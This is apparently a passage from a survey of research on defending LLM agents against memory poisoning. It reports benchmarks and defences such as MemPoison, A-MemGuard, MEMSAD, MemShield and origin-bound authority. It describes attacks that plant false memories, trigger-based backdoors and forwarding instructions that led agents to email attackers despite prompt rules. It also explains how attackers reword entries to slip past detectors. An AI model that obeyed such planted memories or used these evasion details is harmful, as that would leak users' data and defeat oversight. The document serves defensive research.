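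Faizan gives no measurements, only a short program, described as a proof of concept, that scores entries by a simpler set of rules. An entry gets 25 points if no user has confirmed it and 25 if it contains a word such as "support" or "contact", and the program blocks any entry that scores at least 50. Rules about wording can easily catch harmless notes, and this program would block an unconfirmed note that the user prefers to contact clients by phone.

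The contradiction check does not depend on suspicious wording, so it may catch a plain false fact that a prompt-injection detector misses. It helps only if the store already holds the correct fact and the check detects the conflict. Scoring entries one at a time cannot catch those that do harm only in combination. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) reports that scoring makes poisoning harder, but the agent still trusts whatever gets through.

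None of these studies measured how well asking the user to confirm a memory entry works as a defence. On OpenClaw, the attack with the highest storage rate in MPBench was the one that waited for the user's ordinary reply, so a "yes" in conversation is weak evidence that the user agreed to a particular memory. Approval in a separate dialogue that shows the exact text and its source would be stronger evidence, but frequent requests would probably lead people to approve them without reading.

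### OWASP's Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard is free software that implements some of these checks by examining every read and write between an agent and its memory store. According to OWASP, its detectors look for signs of prompt injection, leaked passwords or personal data, changes to protected fields, entries of unusual size and unusually rapid changes. The operator's rules determine whether the guard allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks an entry. The guard also stores hashes of fields that should never change, and takes snapshots so the operator can restore an earlier state. If an operator used it for memory files like Claude Code's, the hashes could reveal changes made by an outside script.

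Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports a benchmark of 40 attacks and 15 harmless entries. The guard caught 37 of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless entries. A check typically took 59 microseconds. Two of the missed attacks were access keys slightly too long for the guard to recognise, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit.

Fifteen harmless entries are too few to establish a low false positive rate. The attacks were also kinds that the rules describe: injected instructions, changes to protected fields, leaked data and oversized entries. None of these categories covers a plausible false fact in ordinary words, which was the hardest kind of attack for the detectors on MPBench. The rules are public, but testing against attackers who have read them was still only planned in June 2026. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, calls the current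 detectors a first layer.

### Trust scores for a health-records agent

A language model can judge an entry's content where fixed rules cannot. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers clinicians' questions by writing code to search patient records. All users share the agent's memory, which stores earlier questions and solutions as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who tries to make the agent return one patient's records when someone asks about another.

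MINJA poisons an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. Its inventors reported that it got poisoned entries into memory more than 95% of the time and produced the wrong answer more than 70% of the time on most data sets. Sunil and colleagues argue that those tests used idealised conditions, with little in the memory beforehand. They repeated the attack with 50 different wordings, first on an empty memory and then on one that already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

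| Model | Attack success rate, empty memory | Six genuine entries, agent retrieves 3 | Six genuine entries, agent retrieves 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | about 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 0% | 27% |

With GPT-4o-mini, most of the three entries that the agent retrieved from memory were genuine, so the poisoned ones seldom reached the model. With Llama, the injection rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples. Retrieving ten entries instead of three let more poisoned entries through. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made little difference.

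The experiment used one pair of patients and one question, so it shows that existing memory can weaken the attack but not by how much in general. A patient with no earlier entries may be about as exposed as in the empty-memory test. Adding genuine memories also did little to prevent malicious writes in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, where it changed the injection rate by only a few points for most models.

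Sunil and colleagues then added a defence that gives each proposed entry a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model first rates whether the agent's code is safe, whether it is relevant to the question and whether the answer is correct. The program adjusts this rating by comparing the answer with the data set's answer key, by searching for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another and, optionally, by running the code again in isolation. It stores only entries with a high enough score. The defence had an advantage in this test because a real hospital would have no answer key for new questions.

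The researchers ran 101 attack queries on two models with the same default settings, using each model as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 entries reached the scoring step. All scored 0.4 or less, and the defence rejected every one, including harmless ones. The memory stayed empty, so the agent could not learn anything. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those were poisoned.

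Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, but the Gemini scores suggest that calibration would not have helped. Every accepted entry, 54 poisoned and 28 harmless, scored exactly 1.0, and every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less. No threshold could have separated the accepted poisoned entries from the harmless ones. A filter that checked the scores again on retrieval would also have passed them all, at least until they aged, because the scheme gradually lowers the trust of old entries.

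The researchers say the defence filtered for the model's confidence instead of security, because Gemini's confidence in the poisoned entries was high. They suggest checking claims against a database the agent cannot change. Here, a lookup could have shown whether the hospital had moved one patient's records to another patient's number.

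## Checking memories when the agent retrieves them

A check at write time must judge an entry before anyone knows which request will retrieve it. A check at retrieval can also use the request, the other retrieved entries and any record of who wrote each entry. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, researchers have done more defensive work on retrieval than on any other stage of memory.

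### How an agent chooses which memories to read

Many agents retrieve memories by similarity of meaning, using an embedding model that gives texts on similar subjects similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The agent embeds every memory and each new request, then compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*m*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the request and *m* is the embedding of a memory. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The agent places the *K* most similar memories in its context, where *K* is often between three and ten.

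This ranking is based on relevance, not on whether a memory is true or where it came from. When a user's flight has been cancelled, the false note about an emergency booking provider ranks as high as a genuine one.

### What MemPoison tested

Gao and colleagues divide the cases in their MemPoison benchmark into three levels:

- **Level 1 (353 cases):** a single entry is harmful in itself, such as a note that a company's production system has moved to an address the attacker controls.
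- **Level 2 (253 cases):** several entries do harm together. One says that there are two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address.
- **Level 3 (621 cases):** an entry stays inert until a particular task arises, such as an instruction to send a blind copy of every end-of-month financial report to an outside address.

The researchers tested 12 defences on ten models and three designs of memory store. For some of these defences, the table gives the share of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker intended.

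| Defence | Stage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Discount entries from less trusted sources | Retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Compare with trusted entries | Write | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Flag entries unlike the existing ones | Write | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Prompt-injection detector | Write | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
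| Language model judge | Write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Clean the entry, then check it | Write | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| Source discount, comparison and novelty filter together | Both | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

Comparing a new entry with trusted ones nearly eliminated level 1 attacks but left more than a fifth of the others. The source discount did the reverse. It multiplies each entry's relevance by 0.7 if the entry came from the user's own messages, 0.4 if it came from tools and 0.3 if it came from other agents. A level 2 attack works only if the agent retrieves several of the attacker's entries together, and the agent retrieves only three entries in total, so pushing one of the attacker's entries down the ranking can be enough to stop it. A level 3 attack needs only one entry, which probably matches its trigger task closely enough to stay in the top three despite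 the discount.

To confirm that the poison caused the bad answers, the researchers removed the poisoned entries from the agent's retrieved memories and ran the same task again. This corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the level. They also traced where attacks got past the write-time defences. At level 2, the poison entered memory in 39% of cases but the agent did not retrieve all of it. When the agent did retrieve all the pieces together, they changed the answer 84% of the time.

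Gao and colleagues conclude that no single family of defences fully protects every stage. The table supports this, since even the combination fails in about one case in nine. But they overstate their case when they argue that write-time checks are inherently unable to detect level 3 corruption. The language model judge received only the proposed entry, its source and a summary of the store, and it still cut level 3 corruption from 77% to 19%. An instruction to copy financial reports to an outsider, for example, looks suspicious at write time as well as at retrieval.

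The benchmark also understates how much the defences harm normal performance. With most of them, agents answered about 93% to 94% of clean tasks correctly, but the clean runs contained no new updates for a filter to reject by mistake. The researchers set adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of clean memories, so a filter could discard roughly one legitimate update in seven. In a separate test, a control that rejected every update cut corruption to 3.7%, but the agent then answered only 2.2% of the questions that depended on a legitimate update.

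Gao and colleagues tested only one defence that acts at retrieval alone, the source discount, and their agents ranked entries by shared words instead of embeddings. Their results therefore do not cover the more elaborate methods that other researchers have proposed.

### A-MemGuard: comparing what each memory suggests

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, start from the fact that a bad memory can look sensible until the agent applies it. A note that the agent should always give priority to urgent-looking emails is reasonable advice, but it favours the attacker when a phishing message arrives. The defence therefore checks what each memory would lead the agent to do with the current request:

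1. The agent retrieves several related memories, four by default.
2. For each memory separately, the agent's model writes out how that memory bears on the request, then condenses the reasoning into a chain of entities and relations.
3. A scoring function measures how far each chain departs from the others. The program drops any memory whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. The program saves the rejected chain in a separate store of "lessons".
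5. The agent plans its answer from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise it before acting.

The researchers tested the defence on two agents, one that queries health records and one that answers general-knowledge questions. The attack, AgentPoison, plants examples that the agent retrieves when a request contains a trigger. The retrievers in the table are embedding models. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

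| Model and retriever | Attack success, health records | Attack success, general questions | Accuracy on clean health-records tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36% | 36% → 23% | 83% → 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPR | 100% → 36% | 48% → 43% | 63% → 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 13% | 28% → 18% | 77% → 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REALM | 100% → 6% | 54% → 34% | 49% → 39% |

Wei and colleagues say the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That holds for the retrieval stage on the health-records agent, where poisoned memories got through in at most 2.1% of cases, but the end-to-end reductions in the table are smaller. Some of the remaining cases counted as attack successes are probably ordinary mistakes, since the Llama agent with the DPR retriever gave the attacker's answer to 43% of general questions even when no poisoned memory had survived the check.

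The defence also worked against an attack that plants memories through ordinary queries. On a set of exam questions, it reduced the attack's average success rate from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

Retrieving more memories made the comparison more reliable, because each additional genuine memory strengthens the majority. End-to-end attack success fell from 42% with two memories to 36% with four, 28% with six and 4% with eight. However, each memory requires at least one more piece of written reasoning for every request the agent handles.

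A-MemGuard depends on most of the retrieved memories being genuine, which Wei and colleagues assume. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the attack in *AgentPoison*, argue that it can fill the whole retrieved set with poisoned entries, which would leave no genuine memories for comparison. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against a few planted entries but fails when an attacker floods the store with entries that agree with one another, because they then become the consensus.

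The method has nothing to compare when the agent retrieves only one record, so an adapted version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) had to skip the check in that case. An attacker can also take over a component with permission to write to memory, such as a plugin. In tests described in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), entries written this way passed a check for unusual entries because they looked normal, and a signature check because their signatures were valid.

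### MEMSAD: scoring an entry against recent requests

An agent retrieves a poisoned entry only if the entry resembles the request, so the attacker has to write something close to the requests they are targeting. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) uses this resemblance as a warning sign. The check runs before storage, but its score estimates how readily the agent would retrieve the entry later.

The program keeps a list of recent requests and compares each proposed entry *c* with all of them:

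*s*(*c*) = ½ × (highest similarity to any recent request) + ½ × (average similarity to all of them)

To decide which scores are too high, it first scores 50 clean entries and calculates their mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. It then rejects a new entry if

*s*(*c*) > *μ* + *κσ*

with *κ* set to 2. If clean scores followed a bell curve, about 2% of them would exceed this threshold. A larger *κ* raises fewer false alarms and misses more poison.

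Gowda tested the check on a store of 1,000 made-up entries. It flagged no clean entries in 20 trials of 1,000, but it caught only 40% of entries planted by MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries, and 20% of those planted by InjecMEM, which needs a single interaction. The samples were small, at 10 and 15 poisoned entries. In a store of 200 entries, the same setting caught all the MINJA entries and 40% of the InjecMEM ones. Lowering *κ* to 1 raised the InjecMEM figure to 80%, but also raised the false positive rate from 0% to 10%. The InjecMEM detection rate also depended on the embedding model, ranging from 0% to 100% across six models.

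The paper proves that for a version of the score that uses only the highest similarity, any small, continuous change to an entry's embedding that lowers its score also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. An attacker limited to such changes would have to choose between avoiding detection and being effective. But real attackers edit words, which the proof does not cover, and swapping a word for a synonym can leave the embedding almost unchanged. When Gowda simulated an attacker who knew the threshold and reworded entries, 80% to 100% of the entries escaped detection, and the agent still retrieved them as often as before.

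Gowda also reports that a combination of MEMSAD, a comparison with fixed test questions and a hidden watermark in legitimate entries caught every attack with no false alarms. Much of this is due to the watermark, since the other two checks caught only 40% and 7% of MINJA attacks, or at most 47% together. But a watermark fails when the agent itself saves the attacker's content through its normal writing process, which is how MINJA works.

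MEMSAD is cheap, taking about 0.8 milliseconds per entry and no language model calls.

### How the choice of test requests changed AgentPoison's results

Chen and colleagues designed AgentPoison to attack requests that contain a trigger and leave other requests working normally. For requests with the trigger, they reported that the agent retrieved poisoned examples 82% of the time and that the full attack worked 63% of the time.

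According to Gowda, later reproductions tested the attack with requests that lacked the trigger, although the attack is designed to work only when the trigger is present. In Gowda's set-up, requests retrieved the poison 25% of the time without the trigger and 100% of the time with it. The average similarity between request and poisoned entry was about 0.45 without the trigger and 0.78 with it.

Under the plain test, poison would reach only a quarter of requests even if the defence did nothing, and readers might credit the defence with protecting the other three quarters.

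MEMSAD's detection rate against AgentPoison also depends on which requests are in its list of recent ones. It caught none of the poisoned entries when the list held plain requests, and all of them when the list held requests containing the attack's trigger. The second result assumes that the program has already seen the trigger, but an attacker would normally plant the entry first and use the trigger afterwards.

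How often an agent retrieves poisoned entries also depends on what else is in the store. The agent retrieved MINJA's poisoned entries for 65% of requests when the store held 200 entries but only 14% when it held 1,000. In another store of 1,000, which combined made-up entries with knowledge passages from a real data set, the figure was 58%. Gowda also tested Mem0, a memory product that has a language model rewrite information before saving it. The rewriting alone reduced AgentPoison's retrieval rate to zero, while stores that kept the original text remained fully exposed. A defence tested only on original text may therefore address an attack that doesn't work on some products.

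### MemShield: checking metadata first

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for attacks in which at least two of the retrieved entries were poisoned as part of a coordinated effort. Such entries may read like ordinary facts, but their metadata (the stored record of who wrote each entry, when and in what context) can reveal that they are poisoned.

A program first calculates three numbers for the batch of retrieved entries:

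- the share of pairs of entries written close together in time
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
- the largest share of entries that come from the same context, such as one session

A logistic formula combines these measures into a score between 0 and 1. In the researchers' example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat and cheese. The agent retrieves four entries. Three contain the answer yes and come from one writer in one session, two seconds apart. The fourth is a genuine definition, written long before the others. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time (0.50), there are two writers for four entries (1 − 2/4 = 0.50), and three of the four entries share a session (0.75). The combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the program flags the batch without using a language model.

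If the score is below the threshold, the program asks a language model whether each entry is malicious and records the probability that the model assigns to "yes". The program uses the highest of these probabilities as the batch's score and flags the batch if that score exceeds a second threshold.

### Setting the judge's threshold by conformal calibration

MemShield sets the judge's threshold by conformal calibration, a general statistical method for limiting false alarms without assuming that scores follow any particular curve. The developer collects *n* clean batches, scores each one and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate *α*, the threshold is the score at position

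⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 199 clean scores and a target of 5%, the position is 200 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

This works because a new clean batch, if it is no different in kind from the 199 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this figure. The 5% limit holds however good or bad the judge is.

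The condition that the new batch is no different in kind is called exchangeability, and it often fails in practice. An agent may gain new users, take on new tasks or begin to store longer notes, and clean scores may then drift above the old threshold. The guarantee also fails if an attacker has slipped poison into the calibration set, since high scores there raise the threshold and let more poison through. Even without these problems, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 199 clean scores, the real false positive rate for a particular threshold will typically differ from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points. With fewer than 19 clean scores, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no threshold can guarantee a 5% rate.

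Calibration uses no poisoned examples, so it guarantees nothing about the detection rate. A judge that gave random scores would still meet the false-alarm limit, but would catch only about 5% of the poison. Mistral-7B did worse in MemShield's tests. It gave many clean entries a probability close to 1 of being malicious, so calibration set the threshold at 1.0. No score can exceed 1.0, so the judge met the false-alarm limit but caught no poison.

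The researchers calibrated with only 30 clean batches and state a looser bound of *α* + 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of clean batches. With *α* = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 8.2%.

### What MemShield's results support

The tests covered 48 combinations of four models, three retrievers and four data sets, each with 30 clean and 60 poisoned batches.

| Model | Judge alone: detection rate | Metadata check alone: detection rate | Both: detection rate | Both: false positive rate |
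|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |

Almost all of the detection came from the metadata check, and adding the judge did not visibly improve it. The overall false positive rate was 9.6%, and it was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. In their workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das place the results within the 8.2% bound, but that bound covers only the judge. The metadata check adds its own false alarms, because the researchers set its threshold so that about 5% of clean batches would exceed it.

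MemShield also made 68% fewer calls to the judge than a system that judges every entry, but that saving seems to come from the mix of test cases. Two thirds of the test batches were poisoned, and the metadata check caught almost all of them without a call to the judge. The published algorithm sends every batch that passes this check to the judge, and nearly all clean batches pass. In ordinary use, where nearly every batch is clean, the judge would run on about 95% of requests and the saving would shrink to around 5%.

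Detection fell when poisoned entries showed less evidence of coordination. The check caught all batches with four or more poisoned entries, 93% of those with three and 73% of those with two. It is not meant to detect single poisoned entries, so it does not cover MemPoison's level 1 and level 3 attacks. When adaptive attackers disguised one of the three signals, the detection rate was 73% or 87%. When they disguised all three, it was 47%.

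Metadata helps only if the attacker can't forge it. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which describes another defence based on such records, acknowledges that its tests did not include forged records of who wrote an entry or where it came from. The method may also suit a personal assistant's memory less well than other stores, because most entries have the same writer, and a user who saves several notes about a trip in one evening produces much the same pattern as the attack.

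Some poisoned entries can't be detected from their metadata or text. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that when an agent summarises a poisoned document, the stored summary is genuinely written by the agent and looks exactly like a harmless one. Telling the two apart would require a record of the summary's sources.

### What read-time checks cost when nobody is attacking

Almost all the memories that an agent retrieves are harmless, so a check at retrieval mostly examines clean entries. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of such checks on five long conversations with no poison in them. For each of 255 questions, the agent retrieved ten memories and a language model decided whether to trust or drop each one. Bhowmik ran the test three times.

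The read-time check dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged. Because each question draws on ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind review of 50 dropped memories found only two whose content gave a reason to drop them. A write-time check that used the same model blocked just 0.4% of conversation turns. Bhowmik suggests that the rates differ because the read-time check judges a memory again every time the agent retrieves it, and sees only a short extract without the conversation that produced it. The two checks also used different prompts, so their timing may not fully explain the difference.

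The read-time check increased token use by 3.0% and had no detectable effect on accuracy, with a measured gain of 0.6 percentage points (margin of error −2.6 to +3.8). An earlier version of the study reported that the check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but it had run the check and the agent's answers on a different model from the undefended baseline. A later comparison showed that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points.

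## Limiting and monitoring what an agent does with its memories

In the MemPoison tests, the attacker still succeeded in about one case in nine when write-time and retrieval checks were used together. A defender can assume that some false entries will get into memory and control what the agent can do because of them. For example, a false note about an emergency booking provider costs the user money only when someone books or pays. If the assistant makes the booking or payment, the defender can check the recipient and amount instead of judging whether the note's wording looks suspicious.

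### Six defences against one stored instruction

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) compared six defences placed at four layers of an agent. The agent had a memory, a store of company documents and a simulated email tool. Each attack ran over four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. The documents included a false memo ordering staff to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. The attack usually succeeded by getting the agent to send the email to the attacker's address.

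Leong tested nine open models with each defence and without any defence, running each combination 40 times with the poison and 40 times without it, for a total of 5,040 runs. The table gives attack success rates for all nine models and for the seven whose results held up in later checks.

| Defence | Layer | What it does | Seven models | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.6% | 88.6% |
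| Minimiser | Input | Keeps only the relevant parts of the user's request | 100% | 88.9% |
| Sanitiser | Input | Looks for signs of prompt injection in the user's request | 100% | 88.9% |
| RAG Sanitiser | Retrieval | Applies the same test to each document the agent retrieves | 100% | 88.9% |
| RAG LLM Judge | Retrieval | Has a small language model judge each retrieved document | 100% | 88.9% |
| Prompt Hardening | Instructions | Adds four security rules to the system prompt | 100% | 77.8% |
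| Memory Sandbox | Tools | Removes the tool that reads stored entries | 0% | 11.1% |

The four filters did no better than no defence. The two at the input examined only the user's request, which was harmless, while the poison was in a memo. The two at retrieval examined the memo but failed to recognise it as poisoned. One was a classifier built from 60 examples. The other was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the program let a document through whenever that model timed out or gave an unreadable reply. Three much stronger models flagged the same memo, so the result is evidence against these particular detectors, not against checking documents in general.

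Prompt Hardening forbade the agent to email any address that the user had not given in the current session. The models broke this rule, apparently because the memo presented forwarding as a legal requirement. The lower average across the nine models comes from one model that stopped sending the emails, and that model's results did not hold up in a later check.

Memory Sandbox lets the agent save entries and list their names but not open them, so the agent never reads the attacker's address from memory. The defence doesn't need to recognise the poison. None of the defences stopped the agent from writing to memory, which it did in all 2,520 runs with the poison.

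### What restricting the memory tool costs

Leong measured no loss of performance from Memory Sandbox, since agents using it completed 100% of the clean tasks. But each clean run was a single session, so the agent had nothing from earlier sessions to remember. An agent that can save notes but not read them has in practice lost its long-term memory, and the test could not detect that loss.

A less restrictive version keeps the reading tool but removes unauthorised addresses and forwarding instructions from its output. Leong tested this on only three models and treats it as a proof of concept.

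Restricting one tool also leaves other routes open. Leong ran three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI through Amazon's Bedrock service. They got past the sandbox by finding the memo again in the document store, and sent the email in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. A developer who blocks memory therefore has to consider where else the agent could find the same text.

Leong did the comparison alone, using simulated tools, and chose models that had carried out the attack in an earlier screening. Six of the nine are from Alibaba's Qwen family. The document store held only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent nearly always retrieved a malicious one. Leong also ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes answers almost repeatable, and nearly every set of 40 runs ended with either no successes or 40. Running each test 40 times therefore added little more than a few runs would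 have, and the evidence covers only nine models' responses to one attack.

A further test by Leong shows that an agent that does nothing wrong may still carry a dangerous entry. Among the 29 versions of commercial models tested, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the email to the attacker in 40 runs each. But the user had asked only for a draft, and these models almost never sent any email. When the user supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, the attacker received it in all 20 runs with GPT-5.4, 5 of 20 with GPT-5.6-sol and 6 of 20 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

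### Tying an entry's authority to its source

A developer can let an agent read all of its memory but limit which entries may justify an action. Louck (2026) proposes such a design, called origin-bound authority, in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. When the agent writes an entry, the system records whether it came from the user, an approved tool, the agent itself or outside content such as a web page. Only entries from the user or an approved tool can justify an action with real consequences, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data.

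A memory entry can lose its connection to its source, as happens when an agent summarises a web page. A trusted tool may also repeat text that an attacker supplied, or several planted entries may appear to confirm one another. Louck's rule gives a new entry the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, however harmless its wording. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted. Ten untrusted pages that make the same claim do not count as confirmation.

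Before a consequential action, a program applies these steps:

1. It reads the value that matters for security, such as the payee or the recipient.
2. If no untrusted entry supplied that value, it allows the action.
3. If one did, it looks for at least two independent trusted sources that confirm the value, such as the company's supplier register and a bank.
4. If it can't find them, it needs the user's approval for that exact action. The approval works once and does not cover a different payee or amount.
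5. Without confirmation or approval, it blocks the action.

In the travel example, the note about ABC Travel Support came from a web page, so it stays untrusted even after the assistant has condensed it into a list of travel tips. The assistant can't pay the firm based on that note.

The agent can still recommend the firm, because the rule governs its actions but not its answers, and a user who trusts the recommendation may phone the firm and pay it directly. Louck acknowledges this gap. The gap is large in practice because the companies that Microsoft caught planting memories wanted this kind of recommendation.

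### How the rule did in tests

Louck compared the rule with other kinds of defence on eight commercial and open models. In the table, "direct" means the agent acted on an entry taken straight from an outside source. "Disguised" is the average for the three ways an entry can lose its connection to its source.

| Defence | Direct: attack success | Disguised: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
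| Judge whether the entry's content looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% |
| Follow recorded links back to the source | 0% | 47% |
| Track untrusted data within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

Tracking data within one session had no effect because it assumes the stored memories are clean. Adjusting a content judge didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, every setting that allowed all legitimate actions let through at least 26% of the disguised attacks, and the only setting that stopped all of these attacks also blocked every legitimate action.

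Louck also reproduced four published attacks, and none of the 1,152 attempts succeeded against an agent using the new rule, compared with 38% against an undefended agent. With Mem0, which rewrites entries before saving them, the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero and the agent completed as many legitimate actions as before. The rule needs no language model calls and takes about a microsecond per decision.

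These zeros are less surprising than they look, because the tests gave every entry a correct source label and a fixed rule then refused to act on the untrusted ones. They show that the software applies the rule, but a real product would also have to label every entry correctly and know which entry supplied a payee's name. In one set of experiments, Louck's program identified the entry by matching text, which could fail if the agent expressed the value differently. Louck suggests attaching the label to the value itself as it moves through the system.

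The main drawback is extra confirmation. If a legitimate payment relies on an outside document and fewer than two trusted sources back it up, the user has to approve it. Louck did not measure how often this would happen in ordinary work. The confirmation step does matter, though, because when Louck stopped letting two trusted sources clear an action, the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 96% to 77%.

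### What the machine-checked proof covers

Louck also proved that, in a model of the design, an untrusted entry cannot cause a consequential action without two independent trusted confirmations or the user's approval. The model is written in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of possible states and the steps between them, and a program checked all 3,270 states the model could reach. When Louck changed the model to judge entries by their wording or by links to their sources, the program found a sequence that broke this property, in which the agent stores an outside claim, paraphrases it and acts on it.

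The model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions. To extend the result beyond this size, the program also checked every state that satisfies the safety condition, including states the system would never reach, and confirmed that no single step from any of them leads to a violation. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of entries and sessions, but a computer has not checked this extension.

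The proof therefore covers the logic of the gate. It does not cover what the language model tells the user, and it holds only under these assumptions:

- The system labels each entry's source correctly when it writes the entry, and an attacker can't change the label.
- The trusted sources that confirm a value are really independent.
- The attacker does not control the channel through which the user gives approval.
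- The gate can tell which entries supplied the value in a proposed action.

In Cisco's demonstrated attack on Claude Code, a script wrote directly to the memory files, which would test the labelling assumption. A gate would have to treat any entry without a valid label as untrusted.

Louck measured how often attacks succeed when trusted sources are compromised. With one compromised source, no attack succeeded. With two independent ones, 67% succeeded, but none did when the gate required three confirmations instead of two. Attacks using two compromised sources from the same provider also succeeded 67% of the time when the gate counted the sources separately, but never when it counted them as one.

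### Deleting everything that came from a bad source

Louck uses source records to block actions, but an operator could use similar records for rollback, which means removing a poisoned entry and everything the agent derived from it. If the operator learns that the weather advisory was malicious, a program can find the entries that list the page as their source, then any summaries or procedures the agent made from those entries, and so on until there are no more. The operator deletes them all and checks the action log for payments or messages that relied on them.

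Tracing a memory to its source takes more detail than a trust level. A search for "untrusted" would return every note the agent ever made from a web page, so each record has to identify the particular page and the earlier entries that went into it. The records also have to resist tampering. Louck's design keeps a log of writes and decisions in which every record includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit to any record breaks the chain. The chain can't show whether a label was wrong from the start.

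Without such records, the operator has to search for false entries by their wording, which easily misses some. In Leong's experiment, the model gpt-oss:20b split the false memo into two entries in 37 of 40 runs, with the forwarding rule in one and the attacker's address in the other. Deleting the rule would have left the address behind. Some memory systems merge entries, so one entry may combine a genuine fact with a false one. The safest course is to delete the merged entry and rebuild it from the genuine source.

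Restoring a snapshot from before the attack is simpler, but it discards every legitimate note made since then and requires the operator to know when the poison arrived. Either way, the operator also has to delete the original document. In 1,480 of Leong's 2,520 attack runs, the agent searched the document store again during one of the unrelated sessions and could have saved the memo a second time.

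When the operator knows only that the agent did something harmful, *DriftGuard* (2026) looks for the retrieved memory that caused the action. In its airline-booking example, one memory looks suspicious but does no harm, while an ordinary-looking one contains a malicious payment address. Only neutralising the ordinary-looking one changes the outcome. The direct way to find it is to replay the task once for each retrieved memory, leaving out a different one each time.

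### Watching the order of an agent's steps

A monitor can also look for attacks in the log of an agent's tool calls, without reading the memories. If the attacker's address is available only in memory, the agent has to read it there before sending anything to it. One detector, trained on the 2,520 attack runs from Leong's comparison, uses this order of events along with simple counts of reads, drafts and sent emails.

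In later experiments, agents read from memory before sending an email in all 289 successful attacks in which the memory tool was the only way to get the recipient's address. But ordinary work often follows the same order, since an agent may look up a client's preferences and then email the client. Across 13 models, this pattern appeared in 25% to 58% of harmless cases. If one session in a hundred were an attack, fewer than four in a hundred alerts would be for real attacks. A rule based on recipients was no better as a filter, because it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the organisation.

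This weakness was not visible in the detector's training data, which consisted of 1,919 successful attacks and 601 failed ones, with no clean sessions. The detector therefore learned to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones rather than attacks from normal use. The pattern also disappears when the software inserts memories into the prompt automatically, as HERMES does, because there is no reading step to log.

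The detector also reports attacks only after they happen, because it examines the log of the whole session, including the sent email. A live version could pause the agent after the reading, before it sends the email, but it would interrupt a quarter or more of harmless sessions.

A University of Calgary study examined how attacks develop over time. In an article on the technology site Stuff, one of the researchers describes 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks on individual steps could miss the backdoor and slow-drift attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worrying at one stage and better at the next before the harm occurred, so improved behaviour did not show that the agent was safe.

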